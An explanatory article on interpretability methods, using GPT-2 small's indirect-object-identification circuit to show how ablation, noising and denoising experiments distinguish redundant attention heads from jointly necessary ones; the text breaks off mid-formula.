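# Joint and redundant attention heads in the circuits of GPT-2 small: how to tell them apart

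## The model, the task and the heads involved

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It predicts what comes next in a text, partly by using 144 attention heads, which are small units that each move information from earlier words to later ones. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, and researchers in the field often try to identify which heads produce a given behaviour. They usually do this by removing a head and measuring how much the behaviour weakens.

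Removing one head at a time works badly when several heads contribute at once. If two heads can each do the other's job, removing one barely lowers performance, and an investigator may conclude that it does nothing. If two heads work only as a pair, removing either lowers performance a lot, and an investigator may mistake them for independent contributors. Telling redundant heads from jointly necessary ones takes further experiments. A good place to learn them is GPT-2 small's narrow skill of picking the right name to end a sentence, for which researchers have published a map of 26 heads.

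### The model

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four models of the same design that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It has 12 layers and, by their count, 117 million parameters (the usual figure today is 124 million). They trained it only to predict the next token, using about 40 gigabytes of text from some 8 million web pages. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary has 50,257 of them.

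Each input token has a vector of 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The heads and the MLP each take a normalised (rescaled) copy of the vector as input and add their output to the original. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers have no other way to pass information on. Each component's output remains available to all later components unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in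 the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

A head works with four matrices. Three of them convert the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers (768 shared among 12 heads). To find what the head writes at position t, take the query at t and form its dot product with the key at every position s up to and including t. Divide by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

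weight(t, s) = softmax over s ≤ t of [ query(t) · key(s) / 8 ]

output(t) = W_O × the sum over s of weight(t, s) × value(s)

A head "attends" to a token when its weight on that token is large. The fourth matrix, W_O, turns the weighted average of the values back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at t.

Elhage and colleagues point out that this computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and the values and output matrix determine what it takes from them. Two heads can therefore attend to the same name and have opposite effects, one raising the name's logit and the other lowering it. The circuit described below contains both kinds of head.

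### Heads side by side and heads in series

The original description of the transformer hides a fact that matters a good deal here. It stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which looks as if the heads were being mixed. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the outputs. Write L9H6 for head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0, and x₉ for the residual stream at all positions as it enters layer 9. Leaving out the normalisations, the layer computes

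a₉ = L9H0(x₉) + L9H1(x₉) + … + L9H11(x₉)

x₁₀ = x₉ + a₉ + MLP₉(x₉ + a₉)

Every head in the first line has the same input, x₉, which contains no output from any head in layer 9. Deleting L9H9 therefore does not change x₉, and L9H6 writes exactly what it wrote before. No head can supply input to, suppress or compensate for another head in its own layer. This also holds across token positions, because a head can read the streams of earlier tokens only at its own depth, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

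Two heads in the same layer can be redundant or jointly necessary, but only because of how later components (the MLP of the same layer, the heads and MLPs of later layers, or the final normalisation before the logits) respond to the sum of their outputs. If all of these components were linear, the effect of removing both heads would equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose instead that some later component responds only when its input passes a threshold. The heads are redundant if either one's contribution is enough to pass it, and jointly necessary if it takes both. The heads could be identical in the two cases, so their weights and attention patterns would not show which case holds.

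In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal in chosen heads of GPT-2 small by degrees and measured how other heads responded. Changing L9H6 and L9H9 can alter the output of heads in layers 10 and 11, but it can't affect L9H0 and L9H7, which have related jobs, because all four heads are in layer 9.

Heads in different layers have more options, since the later one reads a stream to which the earlier one has already added. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for them to stand in series:

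- In Q-composition the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, and so changes what the later head attends to.
- In K-composition it enters the keys, which changes which positions match a given query.
- In V-composition it enters the values, which changes what the later head carries over once it attends somewhere.

A head in a later layer does not necessarily use the output of a head in an earlier one. Each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. If the subspace the earlier head writes to does not overlap the one the later head reads from, the earlier head may have no effect on the later one. In the toy two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, most heads took no part in any substantial composition.

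### The task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", and this task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Mary is the indirect object (IO), and John is the subject (S), whose two occurrences are labelled S1 and S2. The last token, here "to", is labelled END, and the model has to predict the name at that position.

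The sentences come from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short list of common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across sentences. Each template has two versions, with the two names in either order at the start, so a rule such as "repeat the first name" would fail half the time.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The measure doesn't include any other word. The model gave the correct name a mean probability of only 49%, and most of the rest went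 to continuations that were neither name.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three steps:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove the names that occur more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues tested the second step by repeating the correct name, which should cause errors if the model relies on spotting duplicates. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time. An extra sentence about John, which makes the text just as long, left the error rate at 0.4%. Duplicates therefore matter, but the model still got more than three in four of the altered sentences right. The three steps taken literally would have removed both names and left nothing to output,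 so some other information must help. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

### The 26 heads

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The table follows the paper's list but writes heads such as "9.6" as L9H6.

| Layers | Class | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
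| 0, 3 | Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At S2, attend to S1 and write where the earlier occurrence of the name is |
| 2, 4 | Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | At the token after S1, copy in information about the name just before it |
| 5, 6 | Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1, and signal that the name is a repeat and where it stood |
| 7, 8 | S-Inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At END, attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
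| 9, 10 | Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output |
| 9, 10, 11 | Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | As a group, do little of the copying until the name movers are gone |
| 10, 11 | Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | At END, attend to names and lower their logits |

The table lists the heads in roughly the order they act. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both detect that the name has appeared before. A duplicate token head attends directly to the first "John". An induction head relies on a previous token head, which has written information about the first "John" at the token after it. In other text, this arrangement lets a model continue a sequence it has already seen once. At END, the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and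 pick up what the duplicate token and induction heads have written there. They pass this information into the queries of the name movers, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy her name. All three kinds of composition occur: the previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys, the duplicate token and induction heads affect the S-Inhibition heads' values, and the S-Inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries.

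Almost every class spans two or more layers, so its heads can be both in parallel and in series. L9H6 and L9H9 have no influence on each other. L10H0 does the same job one layer later, and it reads the residual stream after both have written to it. Wang and colleagues warn that the later name movers, backups and negative heads depend on earlier heads of these same classes. Layer 10 holds six of the circuit's heads (one name mover, one negative name mover and four backups), and removing any one of them cannot change the output of the other five.

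Some heads belong on the list less clearly than a table suggests. Wang and colleagues describe the attention patterns of three of them, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, as fuzzy. L5H8 attends to the token after S1 more than to anything else except the start of the text, but with a weight below 0.1. The three were included because of their effect through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, where they seem to strengthen a signal that the clearer heads write. The number of backup heads, eight, depends on a threshold. Wang and colleagues kept those whose effect passed 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. The classes of heads in the later layers have been more stable as a shared reference. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same S-Inhibition heads, name movers and negative name movers.

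The circuit also contains no MLPs. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because only heads move information between positions, and the task needs "Mary" to get from the start of the sentence to its end. The model still needs its MLPs to do the task. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads account for the routing of information, but that routing depends on other parts of the network.

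### Three heads that hardly seem to matter

On this account, the name movers are decisive because they put the answer into the output. Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Someone who started with that experiment might well have concluded that these heads have nothing to do with the task.

Earlier work had shown that models can lose some of their attention heads with little effect on performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, only eight made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and removing four of those improved it. In most layers of that model and of BERT, a language model from Google, a single head was enough. But when Michel and colleagues removed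 heads cumulatively from the whole network, performance held only until about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT were gone, and then fell sharply. These experiments scored whole tasks such as translation, so they don't show which heads were compensating for which.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer on IOI. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the outputs from a different prompt, and counted how often the model switched to the other prompt's answer. Among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, no single head or pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. In each of five other models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in the random seed of their training, exactly one pair was enough, so the minimum depends on a model's particular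 weights and isn't fixed by its architecture. A set of heads can be enough to change the answer without being needed to produce it, so the three-head minimum in GPT-2 small is compatible with the finding that the model can lose its three name movers with almost no noticeable effect.

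## What "redundant" and "jointly necessary" mean in an experiment

Whether two heads are redundant or jointly necessary depends on what happens when both are missing, so the experiment must include that case. A complete test needs at least four runs on the same prompts: one with heads A and B intact, one without A, one without B, and one without either. "Without A" means that the investigator replaces A's output with something that lacks the relevant information, in this case A's output on a corrupted prompt. For IOI, the corrupted prompt is often an ABC prompt, which is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and there is no right answer.

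### The four-run test

Write Y for the score (the logit difference, for example), with the removed heads in brackets and Y(∅) for the intact model. The damage from a removal is the amount by which the score falls:

damage(A) = Y(∅) − Y(A)

damage(A, B) = Y(∅) − Y(A, B)

The cross-interaction is the joint damage minus the two single damages:

cross-interaction(A, B) = damage(A, B) − damage(A) − damage(B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

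Regrouping the terms makes it easier to read:

cross-interaction(A, B) = [Y(A) − Y(A, B)] − [Y(∅) − Y(B)]

This is the damage from removing B when A is gone, minus the damage from removing B when A is present. A positive value means B matters more without A, and a negative value means it matters less. Swapping A and B gives the same value, so the number describes the pair.

In each of the three invented cases below, the intact model scores 3, and removing both heads lowers the score to a floor of 1.

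| Case | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices (redundant) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Both heads needed (jointly necessary) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Additive | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Removing only A does not show whether the two heads are redundant or jointly necessary. A score of 2.9 would also result if A did almost nothing. A score of 1.0 would also result if A did the whole job and B contributed nothing, in which case removing B would leave the score at 3.0 and the cross-interaction would be zero. Removing only the pair does not distinguish the cases either, since the result is 1.0 in every row.

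Perfect substitutes have a cross-interaction equal to their joint damage, and perfect partners have the negative of it. If the joint damage is 2.0, these values are +2.0 and −2.0, and a real pair can fall anywhere in between. A pair can also be asymmetric, with one head backing up the other but not the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that backup heads usually make up for only part of a loss, and they cite a figure of about 70% from earlier work. Suppose the intact model scores 3.0, A normally contributes 2.0 of that, and B contributes nothing until A is removed, when it restores 70% of A's contribution. The score is then 2.4 without A, 3.0 without B and 1.0 without both. The cross-interaction is +1.4, although removing B alone does no damage.

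The test works for any components, not only heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, applied it to the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is +0.216, about a fifth of the joint damage, so the two MLPs are partly redundant. For the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 it was −0.286, which is expected if the later MLP relies on the earlier one's output. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses the same formula, reports sizeable interactions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and finds no general rule for their sign.

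An average over prompts can also mislead. If A and B are redundant on half the prompts and jointly necessary on the other half, the average scores are 3.0, 1.95, 1.95 and 1.0, and the cross-interaction is −0.1. The heads then look additive, although they are not additive on any prompt. This is a practical concern for IOI, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the effect of restoring the head had a standard deviation across prompts larger than its mean. Computing the cross-interaction for each prompt and looking at the spread is therefore useful.

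### What noising and denoising report

Each removal in the four-run test is a form of noising, in which the investigator runs the model on the normal prompt and replaces a component's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the investigator runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's activation from the normal prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, because noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

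If A and B are the only components in the toy cases whose change between the two prompts matters, then running the model on the corrupted prompt is the same as removing both heads, and denoising by restoring A is the same as removing only B.

| Case | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 3.0 → 2.9, effect 0.1 | 1.0 → 2.9, effect 1.9 |
| Both heads needed | 3.0 → 1.0, effect 2.0 | 1.0 → 1.0, effect 0 |
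| Additive | 3.0 → 2.0, effect 1.0 | 1.0 → 2.0, effect 1.0 |

Investigators will miss redundant heads if they only add noise, and jointly necessary heads if they only denoise. Here, doing both to A is enough to tell the three cases apart without removing A and B together, but only because B is the one other component that matters. In a real model, a large gap between the two effects shows that A's contribution depends on something else, but not what it depends on.

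When components act in series, a late one can pass a denoising test by itself, but the earlier ones that supply it may still be essential. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are necessary. Yet denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the restored activation comes from a run in which the head copied "Nobel" normally.

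### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the three cases as logic gates. They analyze edges, the connections that carry a sender component's output to a receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount.

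They built a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, each of which writes a constant 1, so the receiver's input x is 2, 1 or 0 depending on how many heads are active. The function ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The gates differ in what the receiver does with x:

AND: ReLU(x − 1), which gives 1 with both heads, 0 with one, 0 with none

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which gives 1 with both heads, 1 with one, 0 with none

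ADDER: ReLU(x), with one of the heads writing 1.5 instead of 1, which gives 2.5 with both, 1.5 or 1 with one, 0 with none

The cross-interactions are −1, +1 and 0. The heads in the AND and OR versions are identical, and only the receiver differs.

The first of two corollaries that Chen and colleagues draw is that noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not all those of OR gates, while denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not all those of AND gates. Which edges of an OR gate noising finds depends on the search method. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and leaves out any whose removal changes little. It leaves out the first edge of the OR gate that it tests, then keeps the remaining edge, which now carries the whole effect. Testing the edges in the opposite order would have kept the other one. Methods that estimate every edge's effect with all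 the other edges intact find neither.

The other corollary concerns two standards for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output by itself, and complete (in the paper's sense) if the model loses the behaviour when the circuit is removed. The smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible and the smallest that is as complete as possible both contain all the ADDER edges. The faithful circuit also contains all the AND edges and one edge from each OR gate, while the complete circuit contains all the OR edges and one edge from each AND gate. One edge is enough to keep an OR gate working, so a circuit with just that edge can reproduce the output, but removing the circuit leaves the gate's other edge in place and the model keeps the behaviour. A single edge of an AND gate does nothing by itself, but deleting it disables the gate. A circuit can therefore match the model's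 performance very well and still omit half of a redundant pair.

This suggests a way to sort edges in a real model: find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compare them. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit are labeled AND, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit are labeled OR, and edges in both are labeled ADDER. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small on IOI, then checked the labels by removing either one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver. For AND edges, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR edges, removing one changed little. For ADDER edges, removing two changed clearly more than removing one. The sorting depends on the two circuits being of comparable size. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges appear only there and are mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give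 both circuits the same number of edges, which is reasonable but still an assumption.

The three gates also omit components that lower the score. Suppose that A raises the score from a floor of 1 to 4, and a negative head N lowers it by 1, but only when A is active. The intact score is 3, removing A gives 1, removing N gives 4, and removing both gives 1. The cross-interaction is 1 + 4 − 1 − 3 = +1, which is positive even though neither head can replace the other. Such pairs exist in the IOI circuit, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured positive cross-interactions between the S-Inhibition heads and the negative name movers. A positive value is therefore evidence of redundancy only if neither head lowers the score, so interpreting it also requires knowing the damage from removing each head alone.

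### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the gap between the two effects an exact form. Take one component M, a normal prompt n and a corrupted prompt c. Write Y(n, c) for the score when the model runs on n but M's output comes from c, and likewise for the other combinations. There are again four runs:

noising effect = Y(n, n) − Y(n, c)

denoising effect = Y(c, n) − Y(c, c)

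Subtracting one from the other leaves a remainder, which they call the interaction:

interaction = Y(n, n) − Y(n, c) − Y(c, n) + Y(c, c)

Hence

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The idea comes from the statistical literature on causal mediation, where the noising effect is called the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect. The equation is true by arithmetic for any model, but it is harder to determine when the interaction is zero.

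M adds its output to the residual stream, where it joins everything that bypasses M: the stream as it was before, plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Call M's output h on the normal prompt and h′ on the corrupted one, and call the bypass r and r′. If Φ stands for all the later computation, from the stream to the score, then

interaction = Φ(r + h) − Φ(r + h′) − Φ(r′ + h) + Φ(r′ + h′)

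If Φ is linear, the terms cancel. Otherwise the interaction equals the change in M's output, times the change in the bypass, times the average curvature of Φ between the four runs:

interaction = (h − h′)ᵀ H̄ (r − r′)

where H̄ is the averaged matrix of second derivatives. It vanishes if M or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if later components respond to M and to the bypass separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this on 129 small transformers produced by Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into model weights and keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of them the interaction was zero for every component and every pair of inputs. They conclude that such models, which researchers use to test circuit-finding methods, probably do not pose the difficulties that real transformers do.

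The same four runs also let us write the whole difference between the prompts as the denoising effect of M, plus the effect of restoring everything except M, plus the interaction. In the redundant toy case, this is 2.0 = 1.9 + 1.9 − 1.8. Either head alone restores nearly the whole difference, so adding the two effects counts the same 1.8 twice, and the negative interaction subtracts the extra 1.8.

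For a set of components C, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

damage(C) = sum of the noising effects of its members + sum of the cross-interactions of all its subsets with two or more members

The cross-interaction of a subset T is

cross-interaction(T) = − sum over R ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where R runs over every subset of T, including the empty one. For two heads this reduces to the formula of the four-run test; three heads have three pair terms and one term for the trio. Each noising effect can in turn be split into a denoising effect and an interaction, so the damage from removing a set has three parts: what its members can restore on their own, how each depends on the rest of the model, and how they depend on one another. Measuring heads one at a time, by noising and denoising alike, never yields the cross-interactions.

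### Why the sign flips

A redundant head has a negative interaction with the rest of the model and a positive cross-interaction with its substitute. The signs are opposite because the order of subtraction is reversed. The interaction is A's effect when the rest of the model is working minus its effect when the rest is not. The cross-interaction is A's effect when B is missing minus its effect when B is working. In the redundant toy case, B is the only part of the rest that matters, so the interaction is 0.1 − 1.9 = −1.8 and the cross-interaction is 1.9 − 0.1 = +1.8. In the jointly necessary case, they are 2.0 − 0 = +2.0 and 0 − 2.0 = −2.0.

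GPT-2 small has 143 other heads and 12 MLPs, and the interaction value combines A's interactions with all of them. A negative value suggests that A has a substitute somewhere in the model, but doesn't identify it. The substitute may not be the obvious candidate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three backup name movers that had negative interactions, but whose effects hardly changed when the name movers were removed. Comparing noising with denoising is a good way to choose heads to test, but showing that A and B are redundant with each other still requires removing both.

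### One word, opposite results

Papers disagree about which result to call "redundant". Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They divided the joint damage from removing two heads by the sum of the single damages, and called a pair redundant if the ratio was below 1 and synergistic if it was above 1. In the toy table, the ratio is 2.0 / 0.2 = 10 when either head suffices and 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5 when both are needed. They would therefore use "redundant" for heads that are jointly necessary in this report's terms, and "synergistic" for interchangeable heads.

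Two other papers use the same convention. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a model that classifies particle jets, computes the same cross-interaction and reads a negative value as redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), on medical language models, does too, and explains that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects because the two components overlap. By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses "redundant" as this report does, for the name movers together with the backups that can replace them.

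The overlap argument holds when heads are restored. If either head suffices, denoising A restores 1.9, denoising B restores 1.9, and denoising both restores 2.0, far less than the sum. When heads are removed, the argument gives the wrong sign. Removing one head does little damage because the other substitutes for it, so removing both does more damage than the sum of the two single removals. All three papers with the opposite convention remove components.

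For heads 10 and 11 of layer 22, Jain and colleagues report single damages that add up to 0.019 and a joint damage of 0.004. At least one of the single damages must be above 0.009, so removing both heads did less harm than removing that one alone. Backup heads would not produce this result, but two heads with partly opposing effects could. Jain and colleagues measured damage with the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's output probabilities have moved. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. Two equal shifts that add up therefore give four times the divergence of one, so the joint damage is twice the sum of the single damages. Their clearest "synergistic" pair, for which this ratio is 1.74, could be close to additive in the logits. When comparing papers, it is safer to use the four scores than the labels.

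### Floors and thresholds in the measure

A negative cross-interaction can also arise when the measure reaches its lower limit. Suppose that A and B each contribute 2.0 independently, and the four true scores are 3, 1, 1 and −1, with no interaction. If the measure cannot go below 1, the measured scores are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which is the jointly necessary row of the table. Denoising does not reveal the error, because restoring A raises the true score from −1 to 1 while the measured score stays at 1.

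Probabilities and accuracies have a floor at zero. The logit difference has no built-in floor because it can turn negative, as it did when Wang and colleagues removed the later MLPs. One can check for a floor effect simply by removing further components along with A and B. If the score drops well below its value with only A and B removed, the measure still had room to fall, so a floor does not explain the result.

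A threshold causes the opposite error, making additive heads look redundant. In the additive case the scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1. If an answer counts as right when its score is above 1.5, the results become right, right, right and wrong, which is the pattern of an OR gate. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measures redundancy by counting changed answers in a version of Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text. Among the examples where removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer, 85.5% had no single head whose removal did the same. But removing single heads still lowered the margin behind the answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads' effects may simply have added up. Counting changed answers cannot distinguish redundant heads from additive ones, but the four-run test on the margin could.

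## Choosing the prompts, the measure and the replacement value

Before removing any head, an investigator must choose a replacement for its output, a corrupted prompt, and a way to score the answer. These choices can reverse the result of the four-run test.

Suppose heads A and B each write 3 on a normal prompt and 2 on the average ABC prompt. A later component responds if the two outputs add up to at least 5. The score is 1 if it responds and 0 otherwise.

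| Replacement | Both intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output (2) | 3 + 3 = 6, score 1 | 2 + 3 = 5, score 1 | 3 + 2 = 5, score 1 | 2 + 2 = 4, score 0 | +1 |
| Zero | 3 + 3 = 6, score 1 | 0 + 3 = 3, score 0 | 3 + 0 = 3, score 0 | 0 + 0 = 0, score 0 | −1 |

The same two heads are redundant when their outputs are replaced with the average and jointly necessary when they are replaced with zero. Both results are correct. Each head writes a constant 2 on every prompt and adds 1 when a name is repeated. Replacing with the average removes only the added 1, while replacing with zero also removes the constant, which the later component depends on.

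### What each replacement removes

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head writes | Nothing | Later components lose a constant they rely on |
| Average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies within the set | Whatever is the same throughout the set | No prompt may produce the average output |
| Output on another prompt (resampling) | Information specific to the current prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | The head now supplies information about the wrong prompt |
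| Best constant (optimal ablation) | Information specific to the current prompt | The constant that does least damage | The best constant changes with the measure and with what else is missing |

Wang and colleagues decided against replacing a head's output with zero because zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), describes zero ablation as outside the model's normal range by construction and recommends it only when no contrasting prompt is available.

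An average is usually closer than zero to what later components normally receive, but it can still be unnatural. A name mover copies "Mary" on one prompt and "Tom" on another, so its average output is a faint mixture of many names. Resampling avoids this by using the head's actual output on another prompt, but if the head copied "Tom" there, the replacement promotes a name that isn't in the current sentence.

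Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), separate two ways in which a replacement does damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried. Spoofing is the effect of what the replacement puts there instead, which may make the model treat the prompt like a different one, or may conflict with the other heads and produce activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures what the head contributed, so they looked for the replacement with the least spoofing:

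a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss of the ablated model, measured against the full model's own predictions

Gradient descent, starting from the head's average output, finds a*, the constant that works best as a replacement. No replacement that ignores the current prompt can do better. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do better than a*. A randomly drawn output does only as well as many constants do on average, and that average cannot be better than the result for the best constant.

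Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from random IOI prompts, and 33.0% as much as the mean. These replacements all delete the same information, so the rest of their damage is spoofing. For a typical component, then, at least two thirds of the damage these three usual methods measure comes from the replacement itself. The best constant did 88.9% as much damage as resampling from a matched ABC prompt, which has the same template but new names. These percentages refer to the whole predicted distribution, so they may not hold for the logit difference.

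Removing two heads together complicates optimal ablation, because the best constant for A depends on whether B is present. Finding new constants for the joint run can only reduce the joint damage (in the loss that the constants minimise) or leave it unchanged, compared with the constants from the single runs. This pushes the cross-interaction towards the negative, jointly necessary side. Reusing the single-run constants keeps the four runs comparable, but the joint run then doesn't have the best replacement.

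A matched ABC prompt is a sensible default for the four-run test because both heads' replacements come from the same run and so are consistent with each other. It also allows denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that with mean ablation, no corrupted prompt corresponds to the replacement, so the denoising effect and the interaction are undefined. The choice of method may not matter much for the sign of the cross-interaction, which a redundancy claim depends on. On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the cross-interaction of all six pairs among the first four MLPs with both mean ablation and resampling. The two methods gave the same sign for every pair, and no value changed by more than 0.05. This evidence is direct, but it covers only one task and one type of component.

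### Averages over ABC prompts

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, and they had to choose which prompts to average over. IOI prompts would have been a poor choice because every one contains a repeated name. An induction head that marks the second "John" as a repeat does so on all of them, so the average would contain the same signal. Replacing the head's output with that average would therefore make the head seem hardly to matter. If all the averaged prompts had the names in the same order, the average would also preserve the position of the first "John".

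ABC prompts have no repeated name, so averaging over them removes this information. The average still contains whatever the head writes about sentence structure, including that a name should come next, because ABC prompts have the same grammar as the IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep this because they were studying how the model chooses between two names, not how it decides to output a name.

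They also computed a separate average for each template and each token position. The tenth token may be a verb in one template and a preposition in another, so averaging across templates would blur grammatical information unrelated to the names. Treating each position separately also allows finer removals, such as replacing a head's output only at END. However, each average uses few sentences, around seven per template by a later count.

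### The corrupted prompt decides which heads show up

Patching reveals only the components whose output differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which reveal different things. The table adapts some of them.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The correct name and its position | One name is a repeat |
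| John, Mary, Mary | The correct name | Its position, and that one name is a repeat |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name is a repeat | The first two names |
| Anna, Tom, Lucy (ABC) | All the names, and whether any is a repeat | The grammar |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared different corruptions on IOI by restoring one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start, almost all of their methods detected all three. Someone using only the first corruption could wrongly conclude that two of the main heads are unimportant.

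The choice of corrupted prompt also affects whether noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by average noising effect and by average denoising effect, then computed the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders are identical. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 with ABC prompts. On other tasks, too, the correlation was higher when the prompts differed less. It was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where one word changes from singular to plural, and 0.513 for greater-than, where the prompts differ more. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, it was only 0.15 for IOI with ABC prompts.

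Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with a bound that follows from their formula for the interaction. With h for the head's output and r for everything that bypasses it, as before:

|noising effect − denoising effect| ≤ ‖h − h′‖ × ‖r − r′‖ × K

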